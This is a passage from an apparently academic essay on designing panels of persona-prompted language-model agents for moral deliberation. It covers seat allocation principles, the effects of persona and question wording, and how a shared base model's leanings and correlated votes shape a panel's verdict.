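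A comparable requirement for seats would be that replacing one agent with several variants that argue and vote alike does not change the verdict. The official could meet it in the vote count by giving each utilitarian a third of a vote, but the other agents would still hear the case for A three times. *Discursive Representation* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2008) cites an experiment by Weaver and colleagues in which a message's weight in a group depended more on how often people repeated it than on how many people presented it. The experiment involved humans, and language models may differ, but correcting only the votes would leave in place whatever influence the repetition has on the other agents.

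### What counts as one moral view

Dividing a vote among variants requires a way to tell which seats are variants of the same view. Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask what someone should do when unsure which moral theory is correct. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) compare this problem to social choice, the study of how groups make decisions based on their members' preferences. In this comparison, moral theories are the voters, and the number of theories matters.

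One simple answer to moral uncertainty is My Favourite Theory, which tells people to follow the moral theory they consider most likely to be true. A common objection is that the result depends on how they divide up the theories. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, repeats an answer that he and Torpman gave in 2014: two theories count as versions of the same theory if and only if the person is certain that they will never face a situation in which the theories prescribe different things.

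MacAskill had offered a counterexample to this answer. In it, someone is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but is unsure how much more. If 90% credence is split evenly among ten versions of the view, each gets 9%. Utilitarianism, with 10%, then becomes the favourite theory, even in a case where its answer is wrong according to all ten versions.

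Gustafsson replies that the objection must rest on one of two ideas. The first is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, but that rule can lead them through a series of choices that leaves them worse off. The second is that the ten versions belong together, but then there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and defenders of My Favourite Theory can use it. Gustafsson now rejects My Favourite Theory on different grounds, because following it can mean choosing a plan that is worse in expected moral value according to every theory the person finds at all credible.

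The counterexample shows that the effect of splitting a view depends on the procedure. Splitting prioritarianism weakens it under My Favourite Theory, because each version competes alone, but strengthens it on a panel with one vote per seat, where each version gets its own vote.

Gustafsson and Torpman's test offers little help to the official. Act and rule utilitarians will disagree about some possible case, such as whether to break a useful promise, so the test treats their theories as separate and each keeps its vote. Merging seats whenever they agree on the case at hand would merge too many. The care ethicist and the tenants' representative would share a seat because both chose B, and every option with any support would get exactly one vote.

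A more useful test for a panel is to compare its members' reasons. If removing the rule utilitarian takes no argument out of the transcript, its seat added only voting weight. If the agent makes a separate point, such as how future towns will rely on the precedent, it belongs in the discussion. Whether it should also get a full vote depends on what the seats are for.

### Four principles for allocating seats

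Designers can allocate seats according to their credence in each theory, each group's share of the population, who the decision affects, or the range of arguments. Each principle can be applied to the first-round votes in the invented flood case. The table is based on the assumptions that the official has 50% credence in consequentialism and 25% each in Kantian and care ethics, and that a district's representatives vote to protect it.

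| Principle | Seats | First-round votes |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | Two consequentialists, one Kantian, one care ethicist | A 2, B 1, C 1 |
| Population | Three for the eastern district's 1,400 residents, two for the harbour's 900 | A 3, B 2 |
| Being affected | One for each district | A 1, B 1 |
| Coverage of arguments | One each for total numbers, vulnerability, equal claims and relocation | A 1, B 1, C 1, D 1 |

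None of these panels reproduces the original lead for B. Two favour A, and the other two tie. The official therefore needs to choose a principle and explain that choice before seeing how the agents vote.

**Credence in the theory.** Allocating votes by credence suits a designer who wants to know what to do given everything that might be morally true. Theories that seem more plausible get more weight, and a far-fetched view doesn't get a full vote just because someone wrote a persona prompt for it. This also prevents duplicate views from inflating the vote count. If the official divides a 50% credence among three kinds of consequentialist, their combined weight is still 50%.

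But someone has to supply the credences, and people dispute them for the same reasons they dispute the case. An official who is 60% confident in consequentialism gives it a majority of the seats before the debate starts, so if each seat votes as its theory implies, the official's confidence determines the verdict. The principle also fits only moral theories, because a group such as the harbour tenants isn't true or false and so can't sensibly be given a credence. Yet ADEPT, like many real committees, mixed theories with roles such as the nurse and the legal arbiter.

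A council that spends public money has good reason to give each moral view seats in proportion to the share of residents who hold it. If most residents hold one view, a panel that gives it one seat in six doesn't represent them. Proportional seats also make it harder for the designer to favour a theory by giving it extra seats.

Dryzek and Niemeyer object that proportional seats can make the discussion worse. When most members of a group lean one way at the start, discussion tends to push the group's average position further in that direction, an effect Sunstein documented in human groups such as juries. Seats in proportion to the population would reproduce any large majority in the group and might silence uncomfortable views. Dryzek and Niemeyer note that a group can even benefit from a viewpoint that nobody holds, and give the example of the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued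 against proposed saints. A headcount also has to assign each person to one side, although someone may think partly as a taxpayer and partly as a neighbour.

**Being affected.** The people who have to live with a decision have a strong claim to take part in it. They may also know things that outsiders miss, such as which streets flood first or who couldn't afford to move. In an influential account of democracy that Dryzek and Niemeyer attribute to Joshua Cohen, a decision is legitimate when everyone subject to it can join the deliberation. ADEPT's panels didn't meet this standard. The disability-rights advocate spoke for one group of patients and the nurse for bedside staff, but no agent represented the infrastructure workers, who would have received the same extra point as health staff under option 4.

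Dryzek and Niemeyer answer that including everyone affected is impossible, since only a handful of people can deliberate effectively face to face. A computer could run an agent for each of the flood case's 2,300 residents, but a more serious problem would remain, because no resident has authorised an agent to speak for them. Dryzek and Niemeyer raise a similar question about the singer Bono, who claimed to represent people in Africa who had never asked him to. The tenants' representative has even less standing, because it is a model's guess at what tenants would say. A single seat also hides disagreement within a group, since some tenants may want the barrier and others may prefer help to move. Knowing who is affected doesn't settle how many seats each group should have either, since the eastern district has more residents but the harbour's residents may have more to lose.

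Dryzek and Niemeyer defend representing discourses instead of people. They define a discourse as a shared way of understanding an issue, with its own assumptions about who can act, what motivates them and how they relate to one another. They argue that every relevant discourse should be present, however many people hold it, because criticism from all sides improves policies. Most issues involve far fewer discourses than a legislature has members, so a small group can include them all.

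They also describe Q methodology, a way to find the discourses. Researchers collect statements about an issue, choose 35 to 60 of them, and ask people to sort them from "most agree" to "most disagree". Factor analysis, a statistical method, then groups people who sorted the statements similarly. In a study of Russian politics in the late 1990s, this produced three discourses: continued commitment to democracy, nostalgia for the Soviet Union, and support for economic development under a disciplined autocracy. The flood official could have residents sort statements from public meetings and local newspapers, and write one persona prompt for each group. Three utilitarians who sorted the statements alike would share one seat, so the method partly solves the problem of duplicates.

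This method doesn't remove the designer's influence. Someone still selects the statements and decides how many patterns to keep, and Dryzek and Niemeyer worry that this could empower an unaccountable elite of social scientists. A designer who writes the personas without such a study has even more freedom. The people who best fit a single discourse may also be extreme. Dryzek and Niemeyer tentatively suggest choosing them when a group has to generate ideas, and choosing people who draw on several discourses when it has to deliver a verdict, as a jury does. ADEPT's personas resemble the first kind, since each has a single principle and a list of forbidden moves, but Zohny also had them vote on a policy.

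The main objection to this principle is that an argument can be worth hearing without deserving an equal share of the decision. If the relocation advocate gets one vote in four, a view that few residents hold counts for as much as a view that most of them hold. To avoid this, a designer can seat agents to cover the arguments and then weight their votes by credence or population, or hold no vote. An agent without a vote can still influence the others, as the deontologist and the legal arbiter may have done in debate 2.

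## How the wording of persona prompts changes the verdict

An agent assigned to represent Kantian ethics may vote differently depending on how its persona prompt is written. The flood official could write that prompt in one line or in two pages, and the base model fills in whatever the official leaves out.

### From a label to a rulebook

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, used very short personas. Their prompts opened with a phrase such as "You are a progressive person" and continued, "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona." The prompts don't explain what a progressive person would think about the case, so the model has to rely on whatever it associates with the word.

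The prompt "You are a deontologist" has the same gap. Deontologists disagree about whether the number of people affected can ever matter, what to do when duties conflict, and whether a lottery is a fair way to decide, and the label fits all of them. That may be why such labels led to vague speeches in the pilot sessions of Seo and colleagues, who switched to fuller characters. Their class activity also used short role descriptions, each with a stakeholder, an ethical value and a stance. Zohny's persona files for ADEPT are the most specific, with decision criteria and forbidden moves.

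| Prompt for the Kantian seat | What the designer decides | What the base model fills in |
|---|---|---|
| One line: "You are a deontologist" | The name of the theory | Which duties exist, how they rank, whether numbers count |
| A character with an age, a field of study, a writing style and ranked values | Priorities and manner | How the priorities apply, and what could override them |
| A role with a stakeholder, a value and a stance | Which side to take | The reasons for taking it |
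| A file with a principle, typical questions, decision criteria and forbidden moves | Which reasons count and which are off limits | How the criteria apply to the facts |

A longer prompt gives the model less discretion and the designer more. Suppose the official adds a single sentence of guidance to the Kantian's prompt. Here are three candidates:

- "Every resident has an equal claim to protection." This favours the lottery (C).
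- "The duty to rescue is strongest towards people who cannot protect themselves." This favours the poorer district (B).
- "Choose a rule that residents could accept before knowing which district they live in." This favours the larger district (A), which gives a random resident a 61% chance of protection, compared with 50% under the lottery and 39% under B.

A Kantian could defend any of the three. In the original debate, the Kantian's switch gave B its majority, so the choice of sentence could decide the verdict. If the prompt leaves the sentence out, the model picks a version of Kantianism by itself, and the official never sees the choice.

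These sentences differ in moral content, so the choice between them is substantive and the official should be able to defend it. Turning a paragraph into a bullet list is arbitrary, but it can also change what an agent does.

### How far a persona moves a moral judgment

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, tested much richer personas on 131 everyday dilemmas about relationships. In each one, a narrator describes a conflict and the model rates who is more to blame, from 1 (strongly the narrator) to 5 (strongly the others). They chose dilemmas that had divided human annotators, with an average human score of 3.

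Each of the 500 randomly generated personas had an age, a gender, a country, a social class, a political ideology and a set of personality traits. The traits came from the Big Five, a standard model in psychology that covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B judged the dilemmas.

A persona's ideology and personality affected the verdict most. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least, and authoritarian-right personas blamed them most. Open and agreeable personas were more lenient, and conscientious ones were harsher. Age, gender and country mattered less, and social class had no significant effect.

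GPT-4o averaged 2.86 without a persona, and the average for every persona group also stayed below 3, on the side that blames the narrator. The personas changed how much the model blamed the narrator on average, but not whom it blamed more. Claude and Llama showed the same pattern, but Qwen3 didn't consistently lean towards blaming the narrator.

Combining left-wing and right-wing, young and old personas on a GPT-4o panel wouldn't cancel out their biases, because every group is biased in the same direction. On average, the panel would still judge the narrator more harshly than the human annotators did.

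However, a persona could reverse the verdict on the one dilemma a council has to decide while barely changing the average over all 131 dilemmas. This must have happened fairly often, because Liu and colleagues staged debates only between personas that had given conflicting answers to the same dilemma. Chance, rather than the personas, may have caused some of those conflicts.

Two agents debated in turns for up to five rounds, giving a new rating after each turn and stopping early if they agreed. Libertarian personas reached agreement most often, while authoritarian ones took longer and agreed less. When a debate ended in agreement, personas with low openness, agreeableness or extraversion were more likely to have kept their original answer.

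Adding personality to a prompt to make the speeches livelier may affect the verdict. If the official describes the consequentialist as open-minded and the Kantian as stubborn, the Kantian may win simply by changing position less. Neither trait is part of the corresponding moral theory, so this would be an arbitrary influence on the verdict.

Kim and colleagues found that even a one-line persona can reverse a moral preference. They used the Moral Machine, a well-known set of dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit one group or another, and put 10,000 such scenarios to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. For each of nine attributes, such as a person's age or social status, they calculated how much it changed the probability of being saved, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then measured the distance between two opposite personas as

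distance = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + … + (a₉ − b₉)²]

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two personas' preferences on attribute i. For GPT-4o, conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, by far its largest gap. A difference of 0.16 on all nine attributes would give the same total, but social status stood out. GPT-4o without a persona favoured saving people of higher status, and the progressive persona reversed that preference. Among the human participants, political views made little difference, and no demographic group reversed the overall preference on any attribute.

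The two studies may differ because they asked about different issues. Politics bears directly on whether status should count, but less on most quarrels between friends or partners. The flood case sets poorer tenants against homeowners, so it is closer to the status question, and a political label in a persona prompt could plausibly reverse an agent's vote. Kim and colleagues tested single answers from models that are now old, so their figures don't show how large the effect would be in a debate today.

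### The same persona in a different layout

A designer can test whether layout alone matters by changing only the layout of a persona prompt and keeping its meaning fixed. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* reports such a test in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets none.

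The agents played ten rounds with a persona that told them to maximise their long-term payoff and look for exploitable patterns in the opponent's behaviour. One version of the persona was a paragraph of prose, another a bullet list, and the third a table. Each condition had 30 runs. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose version and 23.0% with the bullet list.

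| Model | Largest gap between any two formats | Effect of list versus prose against another agent, compared with scripted opponents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 points | 48.1 points larger |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 points | 46.2 points larger |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 points | 28.7 points larger |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 points | 8.8 points smaller |

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had earlier reported a gap of 76 points for GPT-5.2 and about 1 point for DeepSeek. In both papers, a change that greatly alters one model's behaviour has little effect on another's.

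This was a cooperation game, not a moral debate. The agents picked one of two moves and gave a short reason, without trying to persuade each other. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often a bullet list would change a panel's verdict. They do show that a purely visual edit to a persona prompt, which an experienced designer might consider harmless, can produce very different behaviour.

The last column of the table is relevant to debates because it concerns agents that react to each other. With GPT-5.2, the prose and list versions differed by 27.1 points on average against scripted opponents, and by 75.2 points when both players were agents. A simple model shows how this kind of growth can happen. Suppose each agent cooperates with probability c as long as nobody has defected, and that both agents defect for the rest of the game after the first defection. An agent's average rate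 of cooperation over ten rounds is then

(c + c³ + c⁵ + … + c¹⁹)/10

The agents cooperate 91% of the time if c is 0.99, but only 22% of the time if c is 0.80. A 19-point difference in the opening move grows to 69 points over the game because each defection leads to more defections.

A debate could amplify a small difference in a similar way. If a reformatted prompt makes the Kantian slightly more sympathetic to the tenants in round one, the other agents will respond to that in round two. But a debate can also pull an unusual agent back towards the group, and DeepSeek's result shows that interaction sometimes shrinks the effect of format. We would have to test a moral panel directly to learn which happens.

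Format can also affect whom an agent answers. *The Butterfly Effect* includes a simulated social network in which 100 agents with fixed views discuss AI regulation. When the researchers changed the GPT-5.2 personas from bullets to prose, the agents chose the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, 99.7% of the time, but the same target only 55.1% of the time. More of their targets also held a different view. In the flood debate, the Kantian switched after taking up the point made by the tenants' representative. If it had replied to the consequentialist instead, it might have stayed with the lottery.

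Of the four models in this simulation, DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the largest shift in how often agents engaged with people who disagreed with them. The game used a different DeepSeek version, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a designer can't assume from one test that a model family is insensitive to format.

Prompts also differ in whether they tell the model to be the character or to predict what the character would do. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) studied a game in which agents try to settle on a shared name. Switching from an outside observer's viewpoint to a player's raised the share of runs that settled on one particular name from 35% to 100%. "You are a Kantian" and "Predict how a Kantian would vote" could likewise produce different votes.

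### The wording of the dilemma

A persona prompt goes to one agent, but every agent reads the question, so adding more agents may not offset a question whose wording favours one option. Suppose five agents vote independently and each has a 50% chance of choosing B, so that B wins half of the debates. If a change in the question's wording raises each agent's chance of choosing B to 60%, B wins 68% of the debates, because the majority vote amplifies the effect of the wording.

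Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested single models on everyday dilemmas. Besides making trivial edits and changing the viewpoint, they added short remarks meant to influence the judgment, such as a narrator's claim that most people took their side. The effects of these remarks varied by model.

| Model | Three identical runs not unanimous | Verdict flipped by trivial edits | Flipped by a new point of view | Flipped by persuasive remarks |
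|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |

Comparing the trivial edits with the first column makes the models look somewhat more stable than they are. The first column overstates the noise because three runs have more chances to disagree than a single rerun has to differ from the usual verdict. Even trivial edits probably flipped more of GPT-4.1's verdicts than chance would, but chance could explain nearly all of DeepSeek V3's flips.

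The persuasive remarks didn't always work as intended. When narrators added that others thought they had overreacted, the share of verdicts against them rose by 4.3 percentage points. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised it by 1.9 points. In one case, a man questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models initially said no one was at fault. After the man's closing question became an assertion of innocence, three of the four blamed him.

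Such remarks are hard to classify as arbitrary or substantive. Other people's opinions are weak evidence about what happened, and a narrator's refusal to admit any fault may be evidence of how he behaved. But a designer who copies a complaint or a council memo into the question also copies how its author presents themselves, and the agents may react to that instead of the facts.

Rewording mattered most where blame was unclear. Across all these edits, verdicts that no one was at fault flipped 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that the other party was at fault. Rewording was also more likely to flip the verdict on dilemmas where a model had given different verdicts in identical runs. As a quick check, the official could put the unchanged flood question to the panel's base model several times. If the answers differ, small differences in wording are more likely to matter.

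The models also reacted differently to where the instructions were placed. On 100 unedited dilemmas, moving the instructions to the system message flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's. The same issue arises with persona prompts, which Liu and colleagues put in the system message and Kim and colleagues put at the start of the prompt for each scenario. A designer could easily choose either position without much thought.

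Asking for a verdict also changes the response. When the four models received only the story, with no instructions to judge it, 9.2% of their responses blamed the narrator alone, compared with 38.2% when the prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. About a fifth of the responses to unedited stories assigned no blame, and many offered support and practical advice. A panel that must choose from options A to D can't respond that way, so part of its decisiveness comes from the forced choice.

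The names of the options can also be morally loaded. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, Ye and colleagues kept the payoffs the same but described the two moves as cooperating fairly and exploiting, which generally increased cooperation. The flood official called option A "protect the larger district" and option B "protect the poorer one", so each name contained the main argument for that option. Names like "protect the eastern district" and "protect the harbour district" would leave the agents to bring up numbers and poverty.

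## How the values of one base model enter every voice

Even if the flood official rewrites every persona prompt and renames every option, all four agents still run on the same base model. If that model leans towards protecting the poor, that leaning affects the consequentialist and the Kantian as well as the tenants' representative.

### How training gives a model default leanings

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Some moral views appear in that text far more often than others, so the model learns which judgments usually follow which situations. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on examples of good answers. In preference optimisation, they give it pairs of answers and raise the probability of the preferred one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers and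 training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. The model can come to favour poorer districts without any developer deciding that it should, if the people who wrote or rated the examples tended to prefer answers of that kind.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured how an imbalance in the examples becomes a leaning. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers, and trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on them. The share of training answers from one group ran from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. They then calculated

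agreement with group 1 = n₁/(n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model's answer matched each group's majority. On questions that the training had covered in different words, the models exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the examples came from one group, the model typically sided with that group more than 70% of the time. A weaker version of the leaning carried over to questions that the training hadn't covered. Having the model reason before answering reduced the exaggeration but didn't remove the leaning.

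Later training doesn't reliably remove a base model's leaning. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning sets most of a model's values, and that preference optimisation on widely used datasets mainly reinforces them. In experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues, a second round of fine-tuning on balanced examples restored equal agreement with opposing opinions, but a common preference method undid a strong leaning only when a clear majority of the opinions in its training data opposed it. Smaller models also picked up leanings from a larger model's answers to tasks that contained no opinion questions, so two models with different names can share a leaning.

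### Four routes to the verdict

A leaning can affect where the agents start, how well they argue, how readily they concede and how they finally vote.

A persona prompt may fail to give an agent its assigned view. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, assigned opinions to pairs of agents on twelve statements, from the importance of climate change to whether Bach was a greater composer than Stravinsky. Some agents didn't hold their assigned opinion even before the discussion began. The flood panel's Kantian could likewise start out favoring B (protect the poorer district) because the model leans that way and nothing in the prompt rules B out.

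The quality of the arguments can also depend on the model's own view. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 mostly moral questions and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently when the wording changed. The models then debated one another, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. They won more often when they defended the answer they had given before the debate. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it gave higher ratings to those opposing the model's own answer, especially for clarity and relevance.

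The judge's leanings could explain this mismatch. If Claude 3.5 Haiku shared the debaters' usual answer, the side defending it would win more often, even with worse arguments. When all the members of a panel share a base model, a well-made case for an unpopular option may fail for the same reason.

The same leaning can influence which agent gives way. In most of Brockers and colleagues' discussions, the two agents converged on a position that depended on the topic, and the agent that started further from it moved more. One possible reason is that models move more readily to nearby positions, as Wang and Koch found. If the model behind the Kantian already leans towards B, accepting an argument for B may require only a small change, regardless of the persona prompt.

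A request for a final answer at the end of a debate can make an agent follow its persona less closely. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, compared political debates with and without an announced closing statement. With the announcement, Republican agents moved further from their opening position, usually towards the Democrats. The average extra movement was about twice the distance between their opening position and their average in the middle rounds. Without the announcement, there was almost none. The ratio exaggerates small movements when an agent has hardly changed during the debate, so its direction is more informative than its size. A panel's ballot, which decides the verdict, is also an announced final request.

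### Partisans who drift towards the model's view

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) first clearly demonstrated this drift in debates with assigned political sides. The model itself generated life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats with opposing views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third, "default" agent received only the instruction "You are an American", so that its answers would reveal the model's own leaning.

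The agents spoke in turn. Before the debate and after each cycle of speeches, they rated from 0 to 10 how serious a problem the topic was. These ratings weren't part of the conversation, so no agent could react to them. Taubenfeld and colleagues ran each debate 40 times with different pairs of partisans and averaged the ratings.

The default agent's rating barely moved, while the partisans' ratings moved towards it, mostly in the first cycle. On three of the four topics, GPT-3.5's default agent leaned towards the Democrats, and the Republicans moved a long way towards it. On illegal immigration it had no clear leaning, and both partisans moved towards the middle. Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B showed a similar pattern.

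The partisans drifted in the same direction when the default agent was absent, so they weren't simply deferring to it. Two Republican agents also became more moderate when they debated each other, so compromise with an opponent doesn't explain all of the movement either. By contrast, Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment by Hobolt and colleagues in which discussion among like-minded people made Labour or Conservative supporters more polarised.

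An unstable persona could also produce some of this movement. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, put GPT-3.5 agents with different nationalities into groups of five to discuss international relations. Even in groups that began unanimous, 29% of agents gave a different answer in private after the debate. Across all debates, 15.6% of the later private answers matched neither the agent's original answer nor anything said in the discussion. Agents claimed the wrong nationality in 3.1% of messages.

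Random slips like these could be mistaken for a leaning in the model. An agent that starts at 9 on a ten-point scale has more room to move down than up, so noise alone would make it seem more moderate. To rule out noise as the explanation, an experimenter has to change the model's leaning and see whether the drift changes direction.

### Changing the model and keeping the personas

Taubenfeld and colleagues had a Republican agent running on Mistral 7B answer 100 politically neutral questions 20 times each. They trained the model on the resulting 2,000 answers, which took less than ten minutes, and then repeated the debates with the original personas.

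All three agents followed the new leaning, rating climate change, gun violence and racism as less serious than before and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on a Democrat agent's answers moved the ratings the other way or left them almost unchanged. The persona prompts were the same throughout, so the trained model must have caused the difference.

The training also damaged the model, whose score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem-solving, fell from 59.0% to 48.6% in the setting used for these debates. But a general loss of ability wouldn't lower the ratings on climate change while raising those on immigration. A lighter method that included preference optimisation left MMLU at 57.0% and still cut the default agent's final rating of racism from 8.4 to 0.4.

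Brockers and colleagues found something similar when they trained another model, Mixtral, on messages about climate change from the platform Telegram. They made five versions, each trained on messages with a different level of agreement, and the training changed the position the agents drifted towards. Agents assigned to "strongly disagree" were pulled towards disagreement only in these versions. Without this training, even those agents drifted towards agreeing that climate change is important.

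Both experiments used deliberately one-sided training, so they show that a model's leaning can move every agent, but not how far an ordinary model's leaning moves a panel debating moral questions. The topics were political and scientific, and the models are now old.

### Results on later models

Bandaru and colleagues repeated the three-way debate with five models, including Llama 3.2, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek R1, over ten rounds. Republican agents generally moved towards Democrat positions, while the Democrat and neutral agents mostly stayed where they were. Another model, Mistral 7B, scored each statement from 1 to 7. Taubenfeld and colleagues had found a leaning in Mistral 7B, and that leaning could also have affected these scores.

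Some debates used different models for different agents. On gun violence, the neutral agent shared GPT-4o-mini with the Democrat in one version and Llama 3.2 with the Republican in another, and its attitude stayed balanced in both. Neutral agents in the study tended to be closer to the Democrats overall, but sharing a model with one side didn't move them towards it. A common base model gives the agents on a panel similar leanings, but apparently doesn't make them favour each other.

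A group of agents can sometimes overcome the base model's leaning. Two Republican agents debating illegal immigration with a neutral agent became more extreme, which Taubenfeld and colleagues hadn't seen. Without the neutral agent, one of the Republicans often abandoned its persona and argued against the other.

For models from 2026, the best evidence comes from *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026). Ten agents running on one model, five firmly for electric car subsidies and five firmly against, discussed the issue for 20 rounds. After each round, a six-item questionnaire placed each agent on a scale from −1 to 1. In a control condition, the agents answered the same questionnaire without writing or reading any statements.

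| Model | Average movement alone | Average movement in discussion | Agents on their assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.11 | 0.17 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.16 | 0.33 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 60% |

When answering alone, every agent stayed on its assigned side. In discussion, agents running on GPT-4.1, the oldest of the five models, still did so, but many Claude Opus 5 agents left their assigned sides. A designer therefore can't assume that a newer model will hold a persona more firmly.

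The study by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues only partly replicates the 2024 result. They didn't ask the models for an opinion without a persona, so agents that moved to the middle may have been compromising with each other instead of drifting towards the model's view.

The experiments also tested milder personas, such as a rural mechanic sceptical of electric cars. Among Claude Opus 5 agents, the standard deviation of the positions fell from 0.47 to 0.16 after discussion. It also fell to 0.14 when the agents never heard one another, so the apparent consensus did not depend on discussion. GPT-4.1 agents moved apart without discussion, to 0.60, but discussion brought them closer, to 0.34. The experiments covered only two economic issues, one about electric cars and the other about a four-day working week, and moral dilemmas may give different results.

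### A baseline without personas

A designer can look for drift towards the model's view by asking the model for its view before giving it a persona. Brockers and colleagues used this baseline and modelled how each agent's opinion changes in a round. Without the terms for fading effects and for other biases, their equation is

change in x₁ = α(x₂ − x₁) + β(b − x₁)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two agents' opinions, α is the strength of their influence on each other, b is the point towards which the model pulls them, and β is the strength of that pull. If both agents follow this rule, their average m and the gap g between them change to

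m + β(b − m) and g(1 − 2α − β)

The agents' influence on each other closes the gap between them, but only the model's pull moves their average. Suppose two agents start at −2 and 2, with α and β both 0.2 and b at 1. After five rounds, they nearly agree at about 0.67, whereas without the pull they would be approaching 0.

The point of convergence was often close to the model's answer without a persona. The pull towards it was the largest influence for most of the six models, but the agents' influence on each other tended to matter more for GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1. Those two models also moved least overall, so this partly reflects a weak pull rather than strong persuasion. The equation assumes that the agents influence each other equally. If one agent has better arguments, the average can move without any pull from the model.

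For the flood panel, the official could ask the base model the question a hundred times with no persona, shuffling the options and varying the wording, and then have each persona vote alone before the debate. If the model chooses B in most of the runs, and the personas start out divided but move to B during the debate, the model's own leaning becomes a serious explanation for the majority.

The baseline is limited because a model may have no stable default answer to a contested question. Carro and colleagues had to drop 155 of their 300 questions because at least one model changed its answer when they reworded the scenario. A supposedly neutral persona isn't a safe substitute for no persona. The neutral agents that Bandaru and colleagues ran on Gemma often took a side, sometimes a more extreme one than the partisan agents took.

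A baseline would also help test Zohny's suggestion that o3's leaning may explain why both ADEPT panels chose option 2, the weighted lottery. A researcher could first ask o3 the question many times without a persona, then have each persona vote before reading any speeches. The researcher could then run both panels repeatedly on another model that chooses a different option by default. ADEPT reads its model settings from a separate file, so the scenario and persona files could stay the same.

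If option 2 wins only on models that already prefer it, that preference is the likely cause. If it also wins on a model that prefers option 1, the personas or the arguments must be overcoming the model's preference, and votes cast before the debate would help show which of the two is responsible. If every available model prefers option 2, the researcher would have to train an open model to prefer option 1, as Taubenfeld and colleagues trained Mistral to lean Republican.

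### The effective number of voices

Four votes out of six sound like a majority of six people, but correlated votes carry less information. Suppose each of n agents votes for an option with probability p, and any two agents' votes have a correlation of r. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the variance of the option's share of the votes:

variance = p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]/n

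With k independent voters, the variance would be p(1 − p)/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of voices:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Six voices with r = 0.8 count as 6/5, or 1.2.

| Correlation r | 4 voices | 6 voices | 12 voices | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
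| 0.8 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

The limit is 1/r, no matter how many agents the designer adds. For questions with correct answers, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) concludes that a larger panel isn't necessarily much more reliable if a shared bias moves many agents to the same wrong answer.

Measured correlations on such questions can be high. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that even nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges. Neither result applies directly to a moral panel, because these models weren't playing characters with opposing views. Personas should lower the correlation,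 but they may not lower it enough.

The formula assumes yes-or-no votes, the same p for every agent and the same r for every pair. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) states similar conditions for judges, with equal accuracy and a common correlation between their errors. A consequentialist and a Kantian don't have the same probability of choosing a lottery, so the result is only a rough guide for a panel.

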